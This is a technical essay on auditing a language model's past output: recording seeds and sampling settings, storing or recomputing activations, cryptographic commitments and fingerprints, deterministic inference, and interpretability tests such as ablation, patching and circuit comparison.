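Song's system leaves the provider more control. Its noise depends on a secret key that the provider commits to in advance and a fresh random number that the server draws for each attempt. Song says the system doesn't protect against a provider that keeps redrawing that number. The default limit also lets just under half of the tokens break the rules, so a provider could swap "Take" for "Ask" at one step and still satisfy the statement.

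It would be better for auditing if both the provider and the client contributed to the seed. The provider could commit to a random number before the client sends one, and the seed could be a hash of the two. Neither side could then control the sampling. The provider could still abandon a run it disliked, so the record should list abandoned runs.

### What to record

"Seed 42" means nothing without the procedure that turns it into a token. The record needs:

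- **The seed and how each draw follows from it.** *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes software that computes each draw from the request's seed and the token's position, so different GPUs can reproduce it without storing anything. If a sampler instead takes its numbers from one running stream, a single extra draw shifts all the later ones.
- **The temperature and truncation settings.**
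- **The sampling method and software version.** Some software, including Hugging Face's library, draws a single number *u* and picks the token whose share of the interval from 0 to 1 contains it. The noise in run 1 came from the numbers 0.405 and 0.666, and gave B. If the other method takes 0.405 as its *u*, it picks A, whose share runs from 0 to 0.62.
- **How the system accepted each token, if it used speculative decoding.** In this technique a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. For one common version, Karvonen and colleagues say the server must record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or a bonus token drawn after the main model had accepted every proposal. They had not tested their method on it.
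- **Any samples that the service rejected or redrew.** If a filter allows up to three draws and keeps the first "Ask", the chance of "Ask" rises from 38% to 76%. The seed of the draw that it kept would not reveal this.

The software version can affect sampling more than one might expect. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the sampler from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Thai and Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.

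### When no seed survives

Without the seed, an auditor who has the weights and the rest of the run record can still replay the pass, report that the network gave "Ask" a 38% chance, and check value claims about the activations. But the auditor cannot check whether the sampler drew the reply or somebody typed it.

If the auditor assumes the sampler did produce the text, the text gives some information about the noise. For example, the sampler can only have picked "Ask" if the noise favoured it by more than 0.5. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses this kind of reasoning to infer noise that fits an observed text, then works out what the model would have generated with the same noise after some change.

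Suppose that deleting the line about homework would raise A's score to 2.5, so that "Ask" needs a lead of more than 1.0. Whether it would still have won depends on what the auditor knows:

| What the auditor knows | Chance of "Ask" after the change |
|---|---|
| The seed, which gives a lead of 0.8 | 0% |
| Only that "Ask" won the original draw | 0.27/0.38 ≈ 71% |
| Nothing about the draw, as in a fresh run | 27% |

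Without the seed, the answer someone is most likely to give about this particular run is wrong. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that inferring the noise always makes the observed token more likely. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), the sampler draws a token that had a 60% chance, and a change then raises that chance to 70%. With the same noise, the sampler is certain to draw the token again, because the change only improved its chances against the other tokens.

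Karvonen and colleagues suggest measuring how probable the text is on average under the model, which gives evidence about the model rather than about a single word. Detecting problems such as quantization this way takes about five to ten times as many samples as with Token-DiFR. The method is also easier to fool, because a provider can adjust the temperature of a quantized model until the average looks right.

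At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, so nobody needs a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Two were close to what they advertised, and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could pass such a test by serving the advertised model only at temperature 0, and the test gives no evidence about how a past reply was sampled at temperature 1. If the service had answered the painkiller question at temperature 0, though, "the network preferred this token" would be true of every token in the reply, except where rounding could decide a near-tie.

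## Keeping activations or recomputing them

Even a complete run record, seed included, doesn't contain activations such as the 7.3 at layer 20. The provider can store them while the model runs, store only a short commitment or fingerprint and produce the values later, or keep only the run record and replay the pass when somebody asks.

### What storage costs

Take a model with 80 layers, a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, and 2 bytes per number. One vector per layer comes to

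$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

for each token, or about 1.31 MB. A 10,000-token conversation takes 13.1 GB, and a service with a million 1,000-token conversations a day would add 1.3 petabytes daily.

This figure counts only the values that leave each layer, and the network computes many more inside the layers. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.1 MiB of intermediate values per token for LLaMA2-13B, a smaller model, which is about 26 times the figure above. Solberg's 600 billion trace entries for a single text would fill 1.2 terabytes at 2 bytes each.

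The alternatives take far less storage. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that activation fingerprints take 5 to 20 bytes per token, or 50 to 200 KB for the 10,000-token conversation. The token IDs in a run record take 40 KB, at 4 bytes each. A replay also needs the weights, which take over 100 GB for a model this size, but one copy serves every run. The provider has to keep that copy after it retires the model.

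Storing only some activations takes little space, but the provider has to know which ones to keep. The vector for one layer at one token is 16 KB, so a provider that relies on a "child user" probe at layer 20 could save the layer 20 vector at the end of every user message. But an auditor who suspects that a hidden instruction produced the advice may want activations from layer 35, which the provider didn't save.

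Stored activations also raise a privacy problem. If a layer's activations identify the input exactly, as Sutter and colleagues argue for transformers, then a provider that deletes a conversation but keeps its activations may still have most of the information in it.

### The trap in a plain hash

A plain hash published with the reply works well if the provider keeps the activations. The provider might instead delete the 13.1 GB, keep only the 32-byte hash, and recompute the activations if a complaint arrives.

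The recomputed file then has to match the original bit for bit. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, so the provider's 7.3 is stored as 7.3125, and the next number down is 7.28125. If the replay produces that lower number instead, the hash changes completely, even if the other 8,191 entries match. The auditor can't tell this harmless difference from a completely different model.

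Rounding the values before hashing may not make the hashes match, because small numerical differences in the replay can push values near a rounding boundary across it. If only one value in 10,000 rounded differently, the hash of a vector of 8,192 values would still fail to match more than half of the time.

### Why a replay gives slightly different numbers

*The hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, by msuiche, gives an extreme example of rounding that depends on the order of additions: (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. A layer adds thousands of products for each activation, and the GPU splits these long sums into parts.

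Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the differences to batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and the batch size often changes the order of additions, which changes the last digits of the painkiller user's activations. The lab says that this also happens on processors other than GPUs. A common alternative explanation is that the parts of the computation finish in an unpredictable order. The lab's test counts against this, because multiplying the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same result every time, bit for bit.

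The earlier figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs at temperature 0 comes from this 2025 study, which used the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. According to msuiche, the outputs were all identical for the first 102 tokens. The activations had probably begun to differ before then, without changing any tokens.

A replay is more reliable than you would expect from that figure, because the auditor doesn't have to generate the reply again. The auditor can run the recorded tokens in a single pass, as Token-DiFR does, so a small difference at one token can't produce a different word and change the rest of the reply. Karvonen and colleagues note that such a pass often processes tokens three to five times faster than generation. Some rounding differences remain, because a single pass groups the computations differently from generation one token at a time.

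Different hardware can also produce different results. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, ran the same software on two generations of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the H100. The results were never bit-identical, and the output scores differed by about 10<sup>−7</sup>. They attribute such differences to the chips' arithmetic units in one place and mainly to software scheduling in another, so the cause isn't settled. They also traced some mismatches to faulty memory, and these mismatches stopped when they switched on error correction.

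Mixture-of-experts models can produce much larger differences. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. An expert may accept only a limited number of tokens at once, so the choice of experts can depend on what other users are sending at that moment, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. A different expert has different weights, and entry 1,412 might then be 2.1 instead of 7.3. The user's own run record isn't enough to reproduce the choice, and the provider can hardly hand over other users' conversations. The provider could instead record which experts each token used, so that the replay can force the same choices. With eight experts per layer and one byte for each, this record takes 640 bytes per token.

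### Making the replay exact

The direct remedy is to always add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab published GPU routines, or kernels, that give the same result for any batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the lab's version and 34.35% for an improved one in SGLang, a program for serving language models.

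Alves and colleagues fix more of the system. Every request specifies the exact software package, driver, GPU type, sampling rule and seed. Their kernels always add partial sums in the same tree-shaped pattern, rather than in the order they arrive. In 10,000 runs over 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, the hashes of the prompt, output scores and tokens matched every time. They still matched when the batch size changed by 20% and when other jobs ran on the same GPUs.

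EigenAI adds 1.8% latency in its developers' own tests. This figure is hard to compare with SGLang's because EigenAI builds on llama.cpp, whose kernels for compressed weights already add in a fixed order, so it may have had less speed to lose.

EigenAI's receipts contain hashes of the request and the output but no activations. They are still useful for a value claim, because if the same program on the same type of GPU reproduces the output exactly, its activations at layer 20 should be the same too. A plain hash of the activations would also work here. The analyst has to read layer 20 without changing the arithmetic, and can test this by checking that the output hash still matches when the reading tool is on.

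The exactness holds only within one family of GPUs, so an investigator needs an H100 for as long as claims about H100 runs may come up. Some operations still go through Nvidia's closed libraries, and the receipts don't yet cover calls to outside tools. Operators post a deposit, and anyone can challenge a result, but only for a fixed period. If someone does, a committee re-runs the request in protected hardware and votes on whether the bytes match. The design guarantees that the evidence stays available during that period, which may be over by the time a regulator asks for it.

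If the proof covers a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, recomputed activations will also match the originals exactly on any hardware. However, many services run a different version from the one the proof describes.

### Proving each layer with NanoZK

A commitment to the activations can be more useful than a plain hash if it comes with a proof of how the values arose. *NanoZK* publishes one commitment at each boundary between layers:

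$$B_\ell = \langle h_\ell, \mathbf{G} \rangle + r_\ell\, U.$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of all activations leaving layer ℓ, **G** is a public list of points on an elliptic curve, *U* is another public point, and *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> is a random blinding number. The angle brackets mean multiplying each point by its activation and adding the results. A separate proof for each layer shows that the values behind *B*<sub>ℓ</sub> follow from the values behind *B*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> under the committed weights. Each boundary appears in two neighbouring proofs, so the provider can't use one set of values as a layer's output and another as the next layer's input.

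Nobody can read the activations back from *B*<sub>ℓ</sub>, because the blinding number makes every point on the curve equally likely whatever the activations were. To support the value claim, the provider would reveal *h*<sub>20</sub> and *r*<sub>20</sub>, and the auditor would recompute *B*<sub>20</sub>. *NanoZK* describes this step only for the final output, but it would work the same way at layer 20. Revealing *h*<sub>20</sub> would expose that layer's activations for the whole conversation.

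The provider can recompute *h*<sub>20</sub> instead of storing it, since the proof uses whole-number arithmetic and replaying the computation in that arithmetic should return identical values. It still has to store the blinding number *r*<sub>20</sub>, because without it even a perfect replay can't be matched to the commitment.

To verify the 7.3, the auditor has to check the proofs from the embedding step up to layer 20. The proofs for later layers are needed only to link that value to the reply. *NanoZK* offers a smaller audit that checks only the layers to which the output is most sensitive, but it misses tampering in the layers it skips. If it skips layer 12, the values at layer 20 could be wrong even though layer 20's own proof is valid. The auditor also can't verify claims about a single attention head, because the commitments cover only what passes between layers.

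The main obstacle is scale. On one CPU, proving a whole layer took 94 seconds at width 128, the largest width measured for this, and the example model is 64 times wider. The reported time for the layer's feed-forward part stays at 6.3 seconds from width 64 to width 768, even though the number of multiplications grows 144-fold. The stated reason is that smaller models leave part of a fixed-size arithmetic circuit unused.

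### Opening single entries

Baser and colleagues commit to the residual stream after every layer in a form that lets the provider reveal one entry at a time. The idea is to turn the values into a polynomial. Suppose there are only two values, 3 at position 0 and 5 at position 1. The polynomial *f*(*X*) = 3 + 2*X* passes through both. The commitment is an encrypted form of *f* at a secret point that nobody is supposed to know. To show that the value at position 1 is 5, the provider divides:

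$$f(X) - 5 = 2X - 2 = 2\,(X - 1).$$

The provider sends the quotient, 2, in the same encrypted form, and the auditor can check that it is consistent with the polynomial and the claimed value. A provider that claimed the value was 6 would have to divide 2*X* − 3 by *X* − 1, which leaves a remainder. The real system uses several variables, one for each axis of a grid of activations. Its security depends on nobody keeping the secret point after a one-time set-up.

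Nobody can recover activations from the commitment, but the auditor sees the entries the provider opens. The commitment takes up 2 bytes per token. For LLaMA2-13B, producing it added 98.6 milliseconds to a 10.2-second run, and the auditor's checks took 12 milliseconds without a GPU.

The commitment fixes the values, but it doesn't show that the model computed them. For that, the auditor picks entries after the commitment is public, asks for their inputs, and recomputes the entries with the model's weights. If a layer is audited with probability *p*, a fraction ρ of its entries is wrong, and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of catching the error is at least

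$$p\,\big[1 - (1-\rho)^k\big].$$

With *p* = 0.5, 1% of the entries wrong and 100 checks, the chance of detection is about 32%. Baser and colleagues report detecting 96% of the attacks they tried, but they write that their method "does not prove full inference correctness".

An auditor interested in entry 1,412 can request it, whether or not it is in the sample, and recompute it from layer 19. That doesn't show whether the values at layer 19 are right. Anchuri and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a trace from the wrong model typically showed discrepancies only in late layers, so checks at random places could easily miss them. Their protocol starts from an output unit, checks it against all its inputs, picks one of those inputs at random, and repeats the process back to the model's own input. An auditor could start such a path at entry 1,412 and read the opened values directly.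 But one path covers only a few of the values that 7.3 depends on, and checking all of them would mean replaying twenty layers.

Like a plain hash, Baser and colleagues' commitment can be opened only with the exact original values. The provider needs all of them to compute a quotient, and a replay that differs in one value gives a different polynomial. To answer a complaint that arrives months later, the provider therefore needs either the stored activations or an exact replay, in addition to the 2 bytes per token.

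### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

Activation-DiFR, the other method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, is designed for inexact replays. The server multiplies an activation vector *a* by a random matrix *P* with only a few rows and stores the result, *f* = *Pa*. The checker replays the pass, applies the same matrix to the new vector *â*, and measures the distance

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert_2.$$

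Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a small rounding difference in the activations gives a small *d*, whereas a hash would change completely.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting an 8-bit attention cache at that level took 0.28 bytes per token when the provider and checker both used H200 GPUs, and 7.25 bytes when the provider used A100s, because an honest provider's results then differed more from the checker's.

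The activations can't be recovered from the fingerprint. With eight rows and 8,192 entries, it gives only eight equations for 8,192 unknowns. TOPLOC's fingerprint, by contrast, contains actual activation values.

For the same reason, a projection is poor evidence about a single entry. With eight rows, the fingerprint moves by about 1/32 of the change in an entry, on average. Replacing 7.3 with 0 would move it by 0.23. If rounding typically shifts each entry by 0.03, it moves the fingerprint by about 0.08. Changing 7.3 to 6.3 would move the fingerprint by only about 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from rounding. A good match is therefore evidence that the replayed vector is about right as a whole, and only for the layer where the server took the fingerprint.

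### How far a probe score may move

Karvonen et al. and Alves et al. measure whether replays agree in their tokens, output scores or fingerprints. Neither reports how much a feature or probe score changes on replay, so a provider that relies on its "child user" probe should measure this itself.

If a replay changes the activations by a vector *e*, the log-odds from a linear probe with weights *w* change by *w* · *e*. Suppose the original score is 0.93, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.59. With random shifts of 0.03 per entry and a weight vector of length 2, the log-odds typically change by about 0.06, and a change of that size keeps the score between 0.926 and 0.934. If the replay selects a different expert and this lowers the log-odds by 2, the score falls to 0.64.

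Systematic differences between two types of GPU could change the probe's score more than random shifts do, if they happen to align with the probe's weights. The provider could replay the painkiller conversation twenty times, with different batch sizes and on different GPUs, and report the range of scores. A range of 0.92 to 0.94 would support the claim that the probe gave about 0.93. A score close to the probe's threshold needs more care, because rounding alone could decide whether the probe labels the user a child.

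### Matching what is kept to the claim

The table gives approximate sizes for the 10,000-token conversation. None of the commitments or fingerprints replaces the weights, which every replay needs.

| What the provider keeps | Size | Can the auditor read an activation? |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per layer, plus a hash | 13.1 GB | yes, directly |
| A plain hash only | 32 bytes | no; it confirms only an exact replay |
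| *NanoZK* boundary commitments, without the proofs | 5 KB | only if the provider reveals the layer and its blinding number |
| Polynomial commitment (Baser and colleagues) | 20 KB | only entries that the provider opens |
| Activation fingerprint (Karvonen and colleagues) | 50–200 KB | no; it confirms an approximate replay |
| Run record | 40 KB for the tokens, plus documents and settings | yes, by replay, usually with small errors |

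The provider doesn't need to store any activations to show that the execution was correct. For a value claim about one entry, the strongest practical evidence is probably the saved vector, with a hash published at the time and a replay that agrees within a stated tolerance. The hash shows that nobody edited the vector later, and the replay shows that the model produces something very close to it. An exact replay from a committed run record is about as good. For a claim about the general state of a layer, such as a probe score well away from its threshold, a replay backed by a fingerprint may be enough.

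To test a causal claim by intervention, a researcher needs the weights and the run record. Saved activations help only to confirm that the replay starts from the right state. For a representational claim, being able to run many other conversations is more useful than having a perfect copy of this one.

Sometimes neither the activations nor the full record survives. Suppose the provider has the weights and the conversation but has lost the system prompt. The auditor can replay the conversation with every prompt the service is known to have used that month. If entry 1,412 is between 7.1 and 7.4 each time, it was probably about 7.3 in the original run. If it ranges from 1.3 to 7.3, nobody can tell what it was unless a surviving fingerprint matches one of the replays.

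If the conversation is gone too, the auditor can still study how the model generally handles questions about painkillers, but can't make a value claim about this run. In the usual set-up, they also can't check the old execution proof, because the conversation is part of the public statement.

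## Testing the interpretation with further runs

Suppose the weights and the full run record are still available, and replaying the run gives a value of 7.3 at layer 20. The provider claims that this value caused the assistant to refer the user to a parent. That claim depends on what the assistant would have done if the value had been different, so proving the actual pass again would add no evidence for it.

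An analyst can rerun a neural network with an internal value changed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the forward pass as a deterministic causal model, in which the prompt comes from outside and earlier values determine every activation. The question "what would the scores have been if this entry had been 0?" therefore has an exact answer, apart from rounding. It is harder to choose which changes to make and to work out what the results mean.

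### The small network again

The exclusive-or network from earlier computes *h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*a* + *b*), *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) and *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub>. Proving all four passes left open two readings of *h*<sub>1</sub>, "count" and "any". At (1, 1), *h*<sub>1</sub> is 2, which favours "count", but the rest of the network may respond to 1 and 2 in the same way.

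To test this, we run the network on (1, 1), set *h*<sub>1</sub> to 1 and leave *h*<sub>2</sub> at 1. The output changes from 0 to

$$y = 1 - 2 \times 1 = -1.$$

The output uses the count. Under the "count" account, *y* is the count minus two, which predicts exactly −1. If 1 and 2 both meant "yes, some input is one", the output should have stayed at 0.

This result has two loopholes. The first arises if the analysts read any output above 0.5 as "yes" and everything else as "no". Both 0 and −1 then count as "no", so the test does not distinguish them, and "any" passes every test that combines values of *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> from the four rows of the table.

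The second loophole is that "any" may be located somewhere other than *h*<sub>1</sub>. The difference *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> is 1 exactly when some input is 1. An analyst who places "any" there will say that the intervention changed the output by switching "any" off, since 1 − 1 = 0. The test rules out the claim that *h*<sub>1</sub> stands for "any", but the hidden layer may still contain it.

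No intervention can distinguish the labelling in which 1 means true from the one in which 1 means false. Setting *h*<sub>2</sub> to 0 on (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 2, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes". An analyst for whom 1 means true reports that if AND had been false, exclusive-or would have been true. An analyst for whom 1 means false reports that if OR had been true, equality would have been false. Both are right, and their predictions always match, because the intervention changes numbers and each analyst translates the same numbers into words. Interventions can also fail to distinguish between algorithms, as in the exclusive-or networks where Méloux and colleagues found two that passed every interchange test.

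### Changing the input

The simplest test on a language model is to edit the conversation and run it again. The auditor could replace "my homework is due tomorrow" with "my tax return is due tomorrow" and see whether the assistant now gives a dose. This is an ordinary run, so the network produces every activation value by itself.

The result depends on the edit. "Tax return" removes a clue that the user is a child but adds one that the user is an adult, and either could change the answer. Deleting the whole line avoids this, but it also removes the deadline. The best edits change only one thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this in a grammar task by changing "The curtains near the scaffold" to "The curtain near the scaffold", which changes the correct verb from "are" to "is" and leaves every other token in place. A one-letter edit can rarely change how old a user appears to be, so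 the auditor will need several different edits.

Edits that add or drop words also shift the later tokens, so activations from the two runs no longer line up by position. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs, limits its patching tests to replaced and misspelt words and leaves out dropped words and added distracting ones.

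If the advice stays the same after an edit, this is only weak evidence that the edited words didn't matter, because the model may have picked up the same information from a mention of a teacher or from the spelling. Editing an instruction can also change the task itself, as *Weight Patching* (2026) points out. If the auditor removes "send all questions about medicines to a parent" and the assistant then gives a dose, the auditor learns that the instruction works but learns little about how the model estimates age.

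### Ablation

To find out which part of the network matters, analysts remove a part and see what changes. This is called ablation. Nobody can really take a number out of a sum, so the analyst has to put something in its place. The usual choices are zero, the average value over many runs, or the value from some other run, which is called resampling. For *h*<sub>1</sub> in the small network, whose average over the four inputs is 1, they give:

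| Replacement for *h*<sub>1</sub> | Output at (1, 0), normally 1 | Output at (1, 1), normally 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 |
| The average, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The value from another row: 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | −2, −1 or 0 |

An analyst who used the average at (1, 0) would conclude that *h*<sub>1</sub> does nothing there, because its value already equals the average.

Ahmad and colleagues put these choices on one scale. They take two matching prompts, on which an activation has the values *a* and *a*′. If *m* is the midpoint between them, setting the activation to *v* is a dose of

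$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the original value in place, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. Suppose entry 1,412 is 7.3 in the child's conversation and 2.3 in a matching conversation with an adult, so the midpoint *m* is 4.8. Setting the entry to zero is a dose of −1.92, well past the adult's value. If the entry averages 3.8 over all conversations, mean ablation is a dose of −0.4. Both changes can be called "ablation", but the first moves the entry about twice as far as the second.

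Other parts of the network may also compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the score for "Ask", and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 1.5. Removing the first neuron also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 2.5. That figure correctly measures the effect of removing the neuron, but it understates the 4 that the neuron added.

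Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is largely the release of opposition that was there all along. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The contribution *E* of a later component to the verdict followed a straight line in the dose,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

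where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dosed neurons. Of 81 later components that they could test, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative, so the component opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted other doses fairly well (an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), but only between +1 and −1. Zeroing entry 1,412 would fall outside that range. The researchers had also picked components whose weights relate to words for truth or falsity, so the share that opposes the signal may be different elsewhere.

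This explanation is probably incomplete. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares two ways of removing a group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Pythia-410M. Certain backup heads contributed more when the group was removed completely, but their contribution barely changed or fell slightly when only the group's direct connections to them were cut. At least some of the compensation therefore seems to happen through indirect connections, and how much of it an analyst measures depends on how they remove the heads.

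Backups are hard to find by removing one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads among the 144 in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely separates these eight from the rest (AUC 0.60). Ranking them by how much that effect grows once the three main heads are removed separates the eight well (AUC 0.94). If the provider reports that removing some component made no difference to the painkiller advice, the auditor should ask what happens when its likely backups are removed too.

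### Patching in activations from another run

Patching is a more targeted test. It takes three runs: the original conversation, a source conversation in which the user is clearly an adult, and the original again with its activation replaced by the one from the source.

Suppose the score for "Ask" minus the score for "Take" is 2.0 in the child's conversation and −1.0 in the adult's. If this difference is 0.5 in the patched run, the patch has closed half of the gap between the two conversations.

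The direction of a patch affects which components it detects. Suppose a clue that the user is a child and a hidden instruction are each enough to produce "Ask". Patching the adult's activation into the child's conversation then changes nothing, because the instruction still produces "Ask". Patching the child's activation into a conversation with neither the clue nor the instruction does produce it. If the model instead needs two things at once, such as a sign that the user is young and a sign that the question is about medicine, removing either one changes the reply, but adding only one to a conversation with neither does nothing. Nobody knows beforehand which arrangement a model has, so it is worth patching in both directions.

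The choice of measure also affects how patching results are interpreted. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses differences in raw scores to judge patches. A measure based on probabilities is too sensitive to small score changes when the model already gives the correct token a low probability.

A successful patch also doesn't show where the information came from. *Weight Patching* notes that the method finds the places where a signal takes effect, including places that only combine signals or pass them on. Layer 20 could be relaying an estimate that the network made at layer 5.

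### States the network never reaches

No input to the small network makes *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> both 1, so the test that favoured "count" put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often do this. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin, and the analyst takes the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*). The patched point is (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the disc. They also tested three popular intervention methods on real models, and all three produced activations that differed from the natural ones.

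Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect the later layers. Others activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and an analyst may then mistake an effect of the patch for an effect of the normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. The harm is slight in the small network, because the formula for *y* shows that raising *h*<sub>1</sub> by one always raises the output by one, but nobody can check a language model just by reading its formula.

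*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a check for this problem. It estimates the mean and spread of each component's activations over ordinary runs and flags a patched activation if its distance from the mean, scaled by the spread, is more than 2. If a flagged patch also has at least 10% of the original effect, the library labels it as probably spurious. By this measure, an ordinary vector with 8,192 independent entries lies about 90 units from the mean, so a cut-off of 2 would flag nearly everything. Setting the cut-off from ordinary runs would be better. The 10% rule would also reject real effects that happen to be large. For the painkiller case, a simpler precaution is to patch in whole vectors from many real conversations and check whether the effect persists when the source conversation is very similar to the original.

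Patching every component of a large model takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates each effect from the slope of the output. The small network shows how this can fail. At (1, 1), the output falls by one for each unit that *a* + *b* rises, so the method predicts that lowering the sum from 2 to 0 will raise *y* from 0 to 2. The real output at (0, 0) is 0, because the ReLUs change the slope as the sum falls. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists this kind of mismatch among the method's known failures, along with effects that cancel out. Attribution patching is useful for finding candidates, but the provider should confirm any effect it relies on with a real patch.

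### A record for each rerun

The original proof covers none of these tests. A run on an edited conversation is still an ordinary run, so the provider could prove it with the same system. But the output of a run with an ablated or patched activation no longer follows from the committed weights and the input alone, so proving that the provider carried out such an analysis correctly is a separate problem.

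At a minimum, each rerun needs a run record of its own, plus a description of the change:

- the layer, token position and component that the analyst altered, and the value they put there
- the full run record of any source conversation
- whether later activations were free to respond or were held at their original values
- the output measure, and the seed if the test compares sampled text

The analyst should also rerun the model with the activation replaced by its own original value. If the scores don't match the original run to within rounding, the patching tool is disturbing the computation.

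Records of failed tests matter as much as records of successful ones. If a provider tries 40 source conversations and shows the auditor only the three that worked, its account is misleading, even if all three records are accurate.

### How much the settings can change the answer

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much an analyst's choices affect the conclusion. He asked whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. He used GPT-2 small and sentences about two people and a gift, like the earlier example with Juana and Kristi's mango.

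His preprint of August 2026 varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the type of ablation, the output measure and the random seed. Every option came from published software. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour sits and how widely it spreads. Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement, because the rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit for the others.

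If we pick two of these 7,561 at random, their statements disagree 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) is that the behaviour is widely distributed and mainly in the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) is that it is in a few components of the late layers.

| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The output measure | 59.4% |
| The type of ablation | 70.1% |
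| The random seed | 73.1% |
| Circuit size, which he also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Random circuits of the same sizes, tested with the same simplified statement, disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, compared with 27.1% for the real circuits, so the real circuits aren't just noise.

The 73.2% partly reflects large differences in circuit size. The 7,561 specifications include 2,492 circuits with only 10 of the network's 32,491 connections, and 2,067 circuits with 10,000. All of the 10,000-connection circuits led to the same statement, and from the counts it must be the one about early layers. At least two thirds of the support for the most common statement therefore comes from circuits that contain nearly a third of the network. It isn't surprising that these led to different statements than circuits a thousand times smaller. The surviving specifications are also unevenly spread across the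 four output measures, since almost all circuits survived under one measure while 78% were lost under another. Mahale reports both problems and calls size the largest influence on the result. The 27.1% is the better guide to how often two careful analysts would contradict each other, and it is still too high for evidence in an investigation.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has published a plan to replicate the study on Pythia-160M but had not run the replication when the preprint appeared.

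### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, seems to suggest the opposite. It covers five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the task of continuing a repeated sequence of words. For each model, the researchers changed only how common the words were and kept the task, the discovery method and its threshold fixed. They extracted 75 circuits.

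The circuits for common and rare words overlapped only partly but were largely interchangeable. In the largest model, they shared about 37% of their connections on average, and even circuits from repeated searches with words of the same frequency shared only about 39%. Connections found only for one group of words helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In the four larger models, moving the activation at the final position from one run to another made the output follow the source run at least 94% of the time, whether or not the words were equally common.

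The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy the answer from the prompt after one cue and recall it from memory after another. In the six networks where separate ablations had confirmed two distinct routes, the circuit for one route did not help with the other.

Mahale discusses this study as the strongest objection to his own. If different circuits are just different samples of one mechanism, the disagreements between his circuits may not matter much. He answers that his circuits don't behave alike, because their agreement is barely above chance. Their Cohen's kappa is 0.015, where 0 means that two circuits are right on the same examples no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they match perfectly.

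This answer is weaker than it looks. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes agree on about 90% of examples, yet their kappa is 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports values near zero for circuits found with words of the same frequency, which its other tests show to be interchangeable. The low kappa for Mahale's smallest circuits is informative, but it isn't the evidence he needs. Those circuits are right only about 51% of the time, so they hardly perform the task, and there is little reason to expect them to share a mechanism.

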